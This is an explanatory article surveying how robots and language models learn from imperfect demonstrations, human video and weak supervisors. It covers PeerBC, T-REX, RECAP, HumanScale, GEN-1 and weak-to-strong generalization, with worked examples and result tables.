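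For their tests on four Atari games, Wang and colleagues stopped training an agent before it was fully skilled and recorded 100 attempts per game. The learners trained only on these recordings, without playing the games. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Policy | Pong | Boxing | Enduro | Freeway | Average change from demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect demonstrator | 15.1 | 67.5 | 150.1 | 21.9 | |
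| Plain cloning | 14.7 | 56.2 | 138.9 | 22.0 | −6.6% |
| PeerBC, $\xi=0.2$ | 18.8 | 67.2 | 177.9 | 22.5 | +11.3% |
| PeerBC, $\xi=0.5$ | 16.6 | 75.6 | 230.9 | 22.4 | +19.5% |
| PeerBC, $\xi=1$ | 16.7 | 69.7 | 230.4 | 8.9 | +2.0% |
| Fully trained agent | 20.9 | 89.3 | 389.6 | 33.3 | |

The 19.5% figure depends heavily on Enduro, where the score rose by 54% but varied widely between runs. The average gain in the other three games is about 8%. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road, so a good policy takes the same action most of the time. At $\xi = 1$, the penalty cancels all credit for taking the same action everywhere, which may be why the Freeway score collapsed. Someone with only the recordings would have to play the game to find out which penalty to choose.

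Removing mistakes may not fully explain the gains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also favours policies that are more certain of their actions. For the driver who turns at the right moment in 70% of recordings, the best policy at $\xi = 0.5$ turns at the right moment 90% of the time, if each of the two actions makes up half of all recorded actions. Always taking the clone's most probable action would have a similar effect without any penalty.

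### Weighting demonstrations by quality

If someone can tell good demonstrations from bad, the learner can give the good ones more weight. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask a person to give some of the recorded state–action pairs a confidence score $c$, the probability that the pair came from an optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of optimal behaviour is

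$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = \frac{c(s,a)}{\alpha}\,p(s,a)$$

where $p$ describes the whole mixture and $\alpha$ is the optimal policy's share of it. If a third of the data is optimal, a pair with a confidence of 0.9 counts 2.7 times and a pair with a confidence of 0.1 counts 0.3 times.

Wu and colleagues argue that scoring a demonstration is easier than giving one, since a basketball fan can recognise a bad pass without being able to play professionally. To reduce the work further, they collect scores for only a fifth of the data. One of their two methods trains a classifier to predict the other scores, and the other uses the unscored data directly.

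They tested both methods on simulated walking and running bodies, using equal amounts of data from each of three policies, one optimal and two half-trained. A pre-trained classifier replaced the human scorer. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal, both methods came close to 1 on four tasks. Training on only the scored fifth of the data, with the same weights, reached only about 0.2 on one task. Imitating all the data without weights also did much worse than the new methods. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm on the one task where they tried it.

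These learners also had to practise in the simulator. A second network learned to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the weighted demonstrations, and the policy earned a reward for behaviour that this network could not tell apart from them. On a real robot, that practice could cost more than the scoring.

A third of the data in the experiment was optimal by design. Weighting can only move a policy towards good behaviour that is already in the recordings, and someone must be able to recognise that behaviour. Later methods try to estimate confidence from the data, but according to *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), the estimates tend to drift towards poor demonstrations when those are the majority.

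### Inferring a goal from ranked attempts

A learner can use ranked demonstrations to infer a reward that favours behaviour better than the best demonstration. Suppose three drivers park 90, 60 and 30 centimetres from the kerb, and someone ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward that rises as the car gets closer to the kerb explains the ranking and also favours parking at 15 centimetres, which nobody demonstrated. However, the same reward favours scraping the kerb even more. If the higher-ranked drivers were also slower, a reward for driving slowly would explain the ranking equally well.

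*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX. T-REX trains a network to assign a reward to each state, so that each attempt's total reward predicts its place in the ranking. The training uses the same logistic formula as a reward model for human comparisons. T-REX then trains a policy on the learned reward and, unlike Christiano and colleagues' method, needs no further human judgement at this stage.

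For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 attempts by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. Twelve attempts give only 66 pairs, so for most games they took short clips from the attempts, formed thousands of pairs, and assumed that the clip from the better attempt was better. This adds errors, since a better attempt can include stretches of worse play, but it gives the network much more training data. They then trained the policy for 50 million frames. The table compares its score with the best demonstration and with a form of cloning that, like T-REX, uses only the screen images and not the player's actions.

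| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, taking the best of three training runs in each. The learned reward agreed with the true score in five games when tested on attempts much better than the demonstrations. In Pong, it was higher for long rallies than for winning. It extrapolated badly in Hero, where the policy scored zero. It also extrapolated badly in Q*bert, but there the policy happened to find a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The Q*bert gain, the largest in the table, is therefore weak evidence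 of how well the method infers what a demonstrator wants.

The ranking can be imperfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated wrong labels on up to about 15% of pairs. When online workers ranked the Atari attempts from video, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When trained on correctly ranked recordings of novice human players, it beat the best human in three of five games.

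Brown and colleagues also tried replacing the ranking with the order in which a learning agent had produced its attempts, assuming that later ones were better. This worked about as well in most of the simulated walking tasks. A company that keeps recordings of its operators' practice sessions could perhaps order them by date in the same way.

*D-REX*, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produces a ranking without labels. It clones the demonstrations, adds increasing noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the noisier attempts lower. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that in complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. It also says that T-REX and D-REX both fix the reward before the policy starts training, so the policy may reach situations that the demonstrations never covered.

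### Joining the good parts of poor attempts

Recordings sometimes include rewards, such as whether the car ended up in the bay. Offline reinforcement learning uses these recordings and their rewards to train a policy without any new attempts, and it can combine the good parts of attempts that were poor overall.

Suppose the car loses 1 point per step and another 100 if it fails. In the first attempt, it swings wide, reaches a point beside the parking bay after 10 steps, turns too late and fails 10 steps later, for a total of −120. In the second attempt, it cuts in, takes 30 steps to reach the same point, turns in time and parks 10 steps later, for a total of −40. Cloning mixes the two attempts, so the car fails half the time. If it copies only the successful attempt, it parks in 40 steps.

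A better policy takes the first half of the failed attempt and the second half of the successful one. To find it, let the value $V$ of a situation be the average of the points collected from there to the end. The value is −80 at the start and −60 beside the bay. The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps is the reward collected along it, plus the value of the situation where it ends, minus the value of the situation where it begins:

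$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Swinging wide has an advantage of $-10 - 60 + 80 = +10$, and cutting in has an advantage of −10. Beside the bay, turning in time has an advantage of +50, and turning late has −50. A policy that takes the actions with positive advantages parks in 20 steps, half as many as the only recorded success.

This works only if the attempts pass through some of the same situations. If the first car had ended up somewhere the second never went, no recording would show how to finish from there. The method also helps little if all the demonstrations are equally good, because every advantage is then close to zero. Finally, the rewards have to be right. If a faulty sensor had marked the first attempt as the success, the same calculation would assign a higher advantage to turning too late.

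A policy can learn from these advantages without discarding the poor attempts. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, note that a mediocre attempt is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre result. They give the policy an extra input, either the total reward that followed or the advantage of the action, and train it by ordinary cloning on all the attempts. To use the policy, they set that input to a high value. The advantage worked better than the total reward as an input, but the method still performed well below the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

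### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Robot developers now apply this idea to large models. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a method called RECAP, which starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.

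A second network learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Its predictions supply the values $V$. The developers label each action in the data as having a positive or negative advantage, then retrain the policy on all the data with the label as an input. They always label the expert's corrections as positive, which assumes that the expert corrects well. When they run the robot, they always set the label to positive.

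The robots tried to fold T-shirts and shorts 300 times in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The number of garments folded per hour rose by 50%. Because no person demonstrated anything new, the improvement came from the robots' own attempts and the success labels. Each attempt could last up to 200 seconds, so the attempts in a round took at most about 17 hours of robot time.

Assembling cardboard boxes took more work. Each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, which could take up to 160 hours in total with a ten-minute limit per attempt. Output fell after the first round but reached twice its original level after the second. RECAP also more than doubled output in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

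Corrections alone would probably not have achieved this. Amin and colleagues note that human takeovers disrupt the robot's work, and that even experts correct inconsistently and can't easily improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore use corrections for large mistakes and rewards for the details. On the T-shirt data, they also tried giving more weight to actions with higher advantages, much as Wu and colleagues weight actions by confidence. The resulting policy succeeded reasonably often but worked more slowly than the one trained by RECAP.

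The method still takes a lot of human time, since people must judge the attempts, reset the scene and intervene. People also judge success in the evaluation, so a fault they overlook would not show up in the results. Other developers have begun to adopt the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops, using a model with separate parts for perception and movement.

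### Whether poorer recordings are worth adding

Adding poor demonstrations to good ones is risky without rewards or quality labels. For *SiMDex*, Lin, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) had about 25 hours of teleoperation data from a two-handed robot and normally used the better half. The rest came mostly from early sessions, when the operators were still learning and often made mistakes or stopped. In one experiment, the researchers added it back and trained on all the data with behavior cloning.

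They did this for a policy trained on robot data alone and for three others that also learned from videos of human hands. The study's main purpose was to compare ways of choosing those videos. SiMDex selects clips whose hand movements resemble the robot demonstrations. Under the standard settings, the policy trained with these clips scored 61.7%, compared with 47.7% for the one trained with randomly chosen videos. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

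| Human videos used | 6.2 hours of good robot data | 12.4 hours of good robot data | 24.9 hours, early sessions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 43.7% | 40.3% |
| Fixed random subset | 30.1% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| Random, from the whole collection | 40.8% | 47.7% | 50.9% |
| Selected by SiMDex | 58.2% | 61.7% | 57.0% |

Doubling the good data helped all four policies. Adding the early sessions lowered two scores and raised the other two. The scores in the last column come from only five trials on each of three tasks, and SiMDex's drop shrinks to 1.5 points when compared with only the first five trials per task with good data. In the runs with human video, the amount of training also stayed the same, so the policy saw each good robot demonstration half as often after the early sessions were added. The experiment doesn't establish whether poorer recordings help or harm.

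Imperfect demonstrations also save little, because an hour with a beginner occupies the same robot and nearly as much staff time as an hour with an expert. Poor teleoperation data is therefore mainly useful when a laboratory already has it, and a method that can tell the good moments from the bad would get more out of it than plain behavioral cloning.

### When a learner can surpass its demonstrator

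PeerBC beat its demonstrator in all four Atari games at $\xi = 0.5$, although Amin and colleagues write that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. A partly trained agent still acts somewhat at random, so its recordings may contain the right action more often than any other single action, and a clone can improve on it by taking that action more consistently. Amin and colleagues are right when the demonstrator's usual action is the problem, as with an operator who always folds slowly and so leaves no fast folds to copy.

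If the better action appears in the recordings but is rare, the learner needs a signal that marks it as better, such as a confidence score or a reward. If it never appears, the learner has to find it by trial and error, and the reward must stay accurate in situations that nobody recorded. T-REX's learned reward did so in Breakout but not in Hero.

During practice, RECAP explores mainly through the policy's randomness and the expert's interventions, which works when the robot already behaves reasonably. It can make the robot's current way of folding a shirt faster and more reliable, but it is unlikely to find a completely different one.

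Practice also doesn't remove a mistake that all the demonstrators share if the same people judge the attempts. For example, drivers who believe parking on the pavement is allowed would mark it as a success.

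## Human recordings in place of robot demonstrations

Replacing expert robot operators with beginners saves little. Recording people doing a task with their own hands is cheap, because it needs only a camera and most people are already good at tasks like pouring a drink or folding a shirt. The recordings don't contain the commands that would make a robot do the same, so researchers estimate them and use the estimates as approximate action labels.

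### From a hand to an action label

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) converts human recordings for use with robot arms that have two-fingered grippers. The person being recorded wears glasses with several cameras. Software combines two of the camera views to locate 21 points on each hand, and tracks the glasses so that head turns aren't mistaken for hand movements.

The next step treats the thumb and index finger as the jaws of a gripper. The gripper's position is the midpoint between the two fingertips:

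$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{thumb}} + p_{\text{index}})$$

Its opening depends on the distance $d$ between them:

$$g = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

If a person's fingertips are 1 cm apart when closed and 11 cm apart when wide open, a gap of 5 cm gives an opening of 0.4. The gripper's orientation comes from the wrist and the knuckles at the base of the two fingers, because the fingertips almost meet in a pinch and no longer define a direction.

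Repeating the calculation for every frame turns the video into a path for a gripper. The action label for each frame is the next segment of that path, and the policy learns to predict it as it would with teleoperation data. On the robot, a controller computes the joint movements that make the real gripper follow the predicted path.

Each step introduces errors, beginning with the hand tracker. *HumanEgo* trained the same policy on 45 recordings of someone putting a croissant on a plate, using four different trackers. The robot succeeded in 95% of trials with the two-camera tracker, but in only 45%, 32.5% and 0% with the three single-camera trackers. A large hand far away looks the same to a single camera as a small hand nearby. If the software underestimates the hand's size by 10%, it places a hand 50 cm away about 5 cm too close. The actual depth errors were 5 to 11 cm, and they were systematic,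 so recording more video would not average them out.

Mapping hand movements onto a robot adds errors, especially for robots with humanlike hands. Lee and colleagues copied the hand movements from 66 recordings onto a simulated robot, which completed the task in only 35% of cases. Its hand usually got close to the object but didn't grip it securely. Their own method, RoboTryOn, first generates a video in which the robot replaces the person. A second network, trained on recordings of real robots, then infers the joint movements from that video. This doubled the success rate to 70%. Neither method captures force, because a video doesn't show how hard someone is squeezing.

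A robot that has to keep its balance may also fail to follow the path it is given. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) transferred whole-body movements to a humanoid robot. In simulation, its hands and feet were on average 11.2 cm from their targets. The researchers repeatedly simulated the movements and adjusted them to correct the remaining error, which reduced the average distance to 3.4 cm. The average score on four real tasks, with partial credit for unfinished attempts, rose from 21% to 52%.

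A policy trained on human recordings learns from images of a human arm, but its camera images show a robot arm when it runs. *HumanEgo* paints over the human arm and draws a virtual gripper in its place. On a flower-watering task, this edit raised the success rate only from 7.5% to 20%. Giving the policy the estimated 3D positions of the hands and objects raised it to 85% with unedited images, and to 95% with edited ones.

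### HumanScale's comparison

*HumanEgo* teaches one task at a time from human recordings alone. Human recordings can also be used for pretraining, a broad first stage of training, after which a small amount of robot data adapts the model to a particular robot. The labels may then not need to be as accurate, since the second stage can correct some of their errors.

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues compared human and robot data for pretraining. They extended Wan 2.2, a model that generates video, to also predict actions. They trained one copy on 5,000 hours of first-person video with estimated actions, and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot, with exact actions. They then trained both copies on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks.

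The researchers measured how far the models' predicted actions were from the recorded ones, so lower numbers are better. They used new recordings of the same 15 tasks and recordings of 25 tasks that were not in the adaptation data. The figures for no pretraining are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Pretraining | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
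|---|---|---|
| None beyond Wan 2.2 | About 0.010 | About 0.027 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

With video, the error was 6% lower on familiar tasks and 20% lower on new tasks than with the same amount of robot data. On new tasks, 100 hours of video led to a lower error than 5,000 hours of robot data, which would cost about $1.5 million at $290 an hour. Adding robot data hardly changed the error on new tasks, whereas each doubling of the amount of video reduced it by about 0.0005, with no sign of levelling off.

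The paper's best-known figures are improvements of 52.5 and 90 percentage points in a real robot's success rate. The abstract presents them as a comparison of equal amounts of human and robot data, but the detailed results compare pretraining on video with no robotics pretraining. The robot placed a cup on a coaster, sorted fruit and vegetables, and used a stamp. With objects from the adaptation data, it succeeded in 40% of trials without robotics pretraining and in 92.5% with video pretraining. With new objects, the rates were 0% and 90%.

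The physical trials did not include the model pretrained on robot data, so the only evidence that video is *better* than robot data is prediction error on recordings, which does not reliably predict success on a robot.

### Diversity and filtering

Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage of video to its diversity. In random samples of about two hours from each source, the people in the videos moved their hands through a larger space, handled a wider range of objects in more ways, and worked in more varied places than the robots did. Robot operators mostly repeat scripted tasks at a fixed station, so each extra hour adds little new. This would explain why more robot data helped on familiar tasks but not on new ones.

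The video also contained more attempts, because people work faster than teleoperated robots and pause less. A hundred hours of video held about 45,000 attempts, compared with 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data. But the number of attempts can't fully explain the result, because 5,000 hours of robot data would contain about 400,000 attempts at that rate, and the 45,000 human attempts still led to a lower error on new tasks.

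Another possible explanation is that the video showed people doing some of the "new" tasks. Ma and colleagues kept those tasks out of the robot pretraining data, but don't say they did the same for the video. If some of the 25 tasks are ordinary household jobs, the video probably includes them. That is an advantage for a developer, who wants the robot to do ordinary jobs, but it would mean that the test partly measured which source already covered the tasks.

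HumanScale also credits its filtering and labelling. The researchers selected the 5,000 hours from HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of video, for variety in objects, skills and surroundings. They did not train a model on unselected video, so the contribution of filtering is unknown. It could be large, since selecting clips raised the SiMDex policy's score by 14 points, although SiMDex selected for similarity to the robot's movements rather than for variety. The best filter may depend on whether the video is meant to teach a particular task or to prepare a model for many.

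### What an hour of someone's time buys

An hour of video costs less than an hour of robot data, so comparing them at equal hours understates video's price advantage. Lee and colleagues found that one person with a fixed camera recorded 214 demonstrations an hour, compared with 38 per person-hour for teleoperation. They then trained policies on different mixtures of the two for four tasks in which the robot picks up an object and puts it in a container.

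| Demonstrations per task | Person-hours for all four tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot | 5.3 | 47% |
| 50 human | 0.9 | 36% |
| 100 human | 1.9 | 52% |
| 25 robot and 25 human | 3.1 | 50% |
| 50 robot and 50 human | 6.2 | 71% |

Each human recording helped the policy less than a robot demonstration did, but took less than a fifth of the time to collect. With 100 human recordings per task, the policy did about as well as with 50 robot demonstrations, for roughly a third of the labour. Using both gave the best result but took the most labour, at 6.2 person-hours. The researchers didn't test human recordings alone with that much labour, which would have been enough for about 330 per task.

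These figures leave out the time and data needed for conversion. Turning a 15-second recording into a robot demonstration takes about 12 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so 400 recordings take more than three days. The networks that do the conversion also had to be trained on 453 recordings of the same robot, including demonstrations of these four tasks. At 38 recordings per person-hour, those would take about 12 person-hours to collect. Human recordings save about 0.85 person-hours per task, so a laboratory starting from nothing would need about 14 tasks to make up for that initial labour.

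*HumanEgo* found that replacing robot data with human recordings improved the policy for the same total collection time. For the croissant task, it fixed that time at 30 minutes and varied the share of human data.

| Share of human data | Success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 25% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

Each rate comes from 40 trials, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the overall rise of 30 points is too large for that. The researchers attribute the rise to smoother, more varied human movements with fewer pauses. The task also requires little precision, since a gripper that is a centimetre off can still pick up a croissant.

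Chen and colleagues found the opposite on one of their tasks, in which a humanoid robot closes a laptop. The policy scored 63% with 50 robot demonstrations and 48% with 100 human recordings, which took 31% less labour. With 200 human recordings it scored only 53%, and the recordings took about 37% more labour than the robot demonstrations, so robot data was the better use of labour. On a second task, pulling a curtain, the policy did nearly as well with 200 human recordings as with 50 robot demonstrations (53% against 57%), and the recordings took 27% less labour.

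The laptop result is uncertain because each score covers only 20 trials with three subtasks, so the gap between 48% and 63% amounts to nine subtasks out of 60. Part of the gap may also come from the conversion, which normally includes drawing a robot arm over the human one in the video. When the researchers left this step out, 200 human recordings led to a score of 62%, nearly as good as the robot data. But leaving it out lowered the scores for the curtain and for opening a fridge, and a developer could not have known this without trying both versions on the robot.

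The two studies differ in how many human recordings replace one robot demonstration and how much labour each recording saves. In Lee and colleagues' tests, about two human recordings replaced one robot demonstration, and a demonstration took 5.6 times as much labour as a recording. With the laptop, even four recordings were not enough, and a demonstration took only 2.9 times as much labour as a recording.

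### Half a million hours

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, a robot model pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data from cheap devices that people wore while they worked. That is about a hundred times as much human data as HumanScale used. The company says the pretraining included no robot data. GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. Teleoperating robots for 500,000 hours would cost about $145 million at $290 an hour.

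Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% on three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Its previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19%. The rise from 19% to 64% is the better measure of what human recordings contributed, because the further rise to 99% also reflects reinforcement learning, more computing and other changes. The company says some other tasks it has tried do not reach 99%.

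Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a successor that can learn from a demonstration without any training. The demonstration is included in the model's input, like an example in a chatbot prompt. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. After ten training updates on five minutes of data per task, its average success rate was 83%.

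The human demonstrations for GEN-1.5 came from people holding a pair of grippers. These recordings show directly how a gripper should move, so software doesn't have to infer how fingers correspond to jaws. In one of Generalist's examples, sweeping a block into a bowl, all five minutes of task data came from people, so collecting data for a new task doesn't always require a robot. However, the company doesn't say whether GEN-1.5's pretraining included robot data, as it does for GEN-1.

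### What still has to come from the robot

Human recordings work well for teaching a robot what tasks there are and how they are done in many settings. Lee and colleagues tested seven tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the robot, and adding 50 human recordings of each raised average success from 3% to 73%. Three of the tasks needed both arms, although every robot demonstration in the policy's training data used only one.

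Robot data teaches the policy how the robot's body behaves, and this knowledge seems to carry over between tasks. Success on the seven tasks fell from 73% to 49% when Lee and colleagues left the 200 robot demonstrations out of training, even though those demonstrations showed other tasks. A robot may also need to move at a different pace from a person. The people in the recordings moved about 25% faster than the teleoperated robot, and slowing the converted demonstrations to the robot's speed raised success on the four original tasks from 76% to 86%.

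The amount of robot data can be small if the pretraining was broad. Ma and colleagues needed 1,500 demonstrations to adapt their model. If each lasted 30 seconds, they would cost about $3,600 at teleoperation prices, compared with $1.5 million for 5,000 hours.

Robot data is hardest to replace where success depends on force or fine precision. Lee and colleagues say their labels are not accurate enough for tight insertions, and *HumanEgo* reports that its method is precise only to about a centimetre. A person could thread a cable tie through a 3-millimetre loop on camera in a few seconds, but a robot copying the movement with a centimetre of error would miss the loop.

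## Training strong models on labels from weaker ones

Robot developers who want better demonstrations can find people to give them, because people handle objects better than the robots that learn from them. But a language model can be better at a task than everyone available to supervise it, and its developer then has to train it on judgements worse than the model's own. Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong learning.

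"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that the labels don't need to teach the strong model a new skill. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to get the model to report it.

### Small models as stand-ins for people

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied this on tasks with known answers, using a small model as the supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on these labels. To see how well the larger model could do, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

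The models answered yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, found the best move in chess puzzles, and predicted which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred. The table gives the share of the performance gap that each method recovered.

| Task | Plain training on weak labels | With the most helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the smallest teacher and largest student |
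| Chess puzzles | Near 0% for the smallest teachers, over 40% for some teachers close to the student in size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Response preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | About 30–40%, but only with correct labels to decide when to stop |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but this doesn't always mean that the training helped. Some large models trained on chess labels from much smaller ones solved fewer puzzles than they had before training. The share of the gap recovered can be positive despite such a loss, because it measures the student's performance relative to its teacher's rather than to its own before training.

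Increasing model size in small steps helped on chess puzzles. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest model. The same procedure helped only a little on language questions and not at all on response preferences.

The large improvement on language questions came from what Burns and colleagues call a confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its teacher. In plain training, the student moves towards the probability $f_w$ that the teacher gives to "yes". The confidence loss replaces this target with a mixture

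$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f$$

where $\hat f$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3. Plain training pulls the student up towards 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.225$, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its "no".

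The same rule reinforces the student's own mistakes, and it did slightly worse than plain training when the student was not much larger than its teacher. It also relied on the researchers balancing the datasets, because it sets the rounding cut-off so that half the answers in each batch count as yes.

Burns and colleagues presented these methods as proofs of concept, since none worked on every task. They took the poor results on response preferences as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models. They measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences and didn't train a policy on its predictions, so the results don't show whether a policy would exploit the student's errors.

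### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be as accurate as the teacher, so it can surpass the teacher only by disagreeing with it. For those disagreements to be right more often than wrong, the student needs another source of knowledge, and pretraining is the obvious candidate.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in a simplified model where learning a task means finding the right direction in a $d$-dimensional space. A random starting direction has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the right one, or 0.001 in a million dimensions. They show that on hard tasks, a student starting from a random direction makes almost no progress when the number of examples is proportional to $d$, even if the labels are correct.

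Pretraining can start the student much closer. If $D$ is its distance from the right direction, the average training step pulls it closer with a strength of at least

$$\mu D - \phi$$

where $\mu$ depends on the task and $\phi$ is the most that the teacher's mistakes can distort the step. With $\mu = 1$ and $\phi = 0.2$, progress is certain until the distance has shrunk to 0.2. Beyond that point the teacher's mistakes may outweigh what is right in its labels. This matches the usual course of such training, in which the student improves quickly and then stalls. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of saved copies of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, from different stages of pretraining. Students began to beat their teachers only after enough pretraining, and the change was fairly abrupt.

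Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a compatible result for small two-layer networks. Pretraining narrows the student's search for a useful feature, and the weak labels help it find the exact one. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

Knowledge is not enough if the student finds its teacher's mistakes easy to learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple kind of student, one that has unlimited examples and trains only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Let $e$ be the teacher's error, $Pe$ the part of it that the student can represent, and $A$ the student's remaining error after training on correct labels. The mean squared errors are then

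$$\text{teacher} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|e - Pe\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = \|Pe\|^2 + A$$

The student reproduces $Pe$, the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, and none of the rest. Its error is lower than the teacher's exactly when the squared norm of the part it can't represent, $\|e-Pe\|^2$, is larger than $A$.

Suppose Anna and Ben grade handwritten essays, and a model learns to grade from typed transcripts. Anna has a mean squared error of 5, of which 4 comes from favouring neat handwriting and 1 from favouring long essays. Ben's error is 3, all from favouring long essays. If neatness is unrelated to the transcripts' content, the model can't learn Anna's preference for it, and those errors average out. With $A = 0$, the model has an error of 1 after learning from Anna and 3 after learning from Ben, even though Anna's own grades are less accurate.

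Now suppose the correct grade also depends on diagrams, which the transcripts leave out, and this gives $A = 2$. The model's error rises to 3 with Anna's grades, which is still better than Anna's own 5. With Ben's grades it rises to 5, so the model is now worse than Ben.

This account doesn't apply directly to a large network that adjusts all its parameters, because such a network can represent almost any pattern in its input. Some patterns may still be harder for it to learn than others. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But when the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly.

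### Choosing teachers and labels

A developer with several possible teachers would normally pick the most accurate one, or weight them to minimise the error in their combined labels. Li and Cai prove that the second approach can also fail badly. Those weights would favour Ben over Anna, even though almost all of Anna's errors would disappear during training. The right weights depend on the errors that remain in the student, so they can differ between students.

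Another approach keeps the teacher but uses only some of its labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict which labels are correct. Its input is the list of numbers that the teacher's last layer produces at the end of an answer, which can carry information about correctness that the answer itself doesn't show. After training on questions with known answers, the network scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

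The table shows some of their results. The "unselected" column is for weak labels chosen without the trust scores, and the last column is for the same number of correct labels.

| Student and task | Teacher | Student before training | Unselected weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME mathematics | 4.3% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
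| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Selection helped in every row, though unselected labels already gave most of the improvement. On general knowledge, the student gained 6.6 points with unselected labels and 7.7 with trusted labels. The student started far ahead of its teacher. Burns and colleagues measure progress from the teacher's score, so by their measure the student would have recovered 78% of the gap without any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring from the student's own starting score.

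In chess, the student probably learned from its teacher mainly what kind of answer the test expected, and used chess knowledge from pretraining to find the moves. A teacher that solves 6.9% of puzzles can hardly have taught a student to solve 38% of them. The gain looks more impressive in chess because the students started at zero.

Qwen3-14B scored higher when trained on trusted labels than on correct ones, mostly because of which puzzles the trusted labels covered. About 95% of the trusted labels were correct. When the researchers corrected the rest, the student scored 43.6%, slightly below the 44.1% it had reached with the teacher's own labels. A strong chess program rated some of the moves marked as wrong above the official solutions. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but choosing equally easy puzzles without regard to trust did not help the two largest students.

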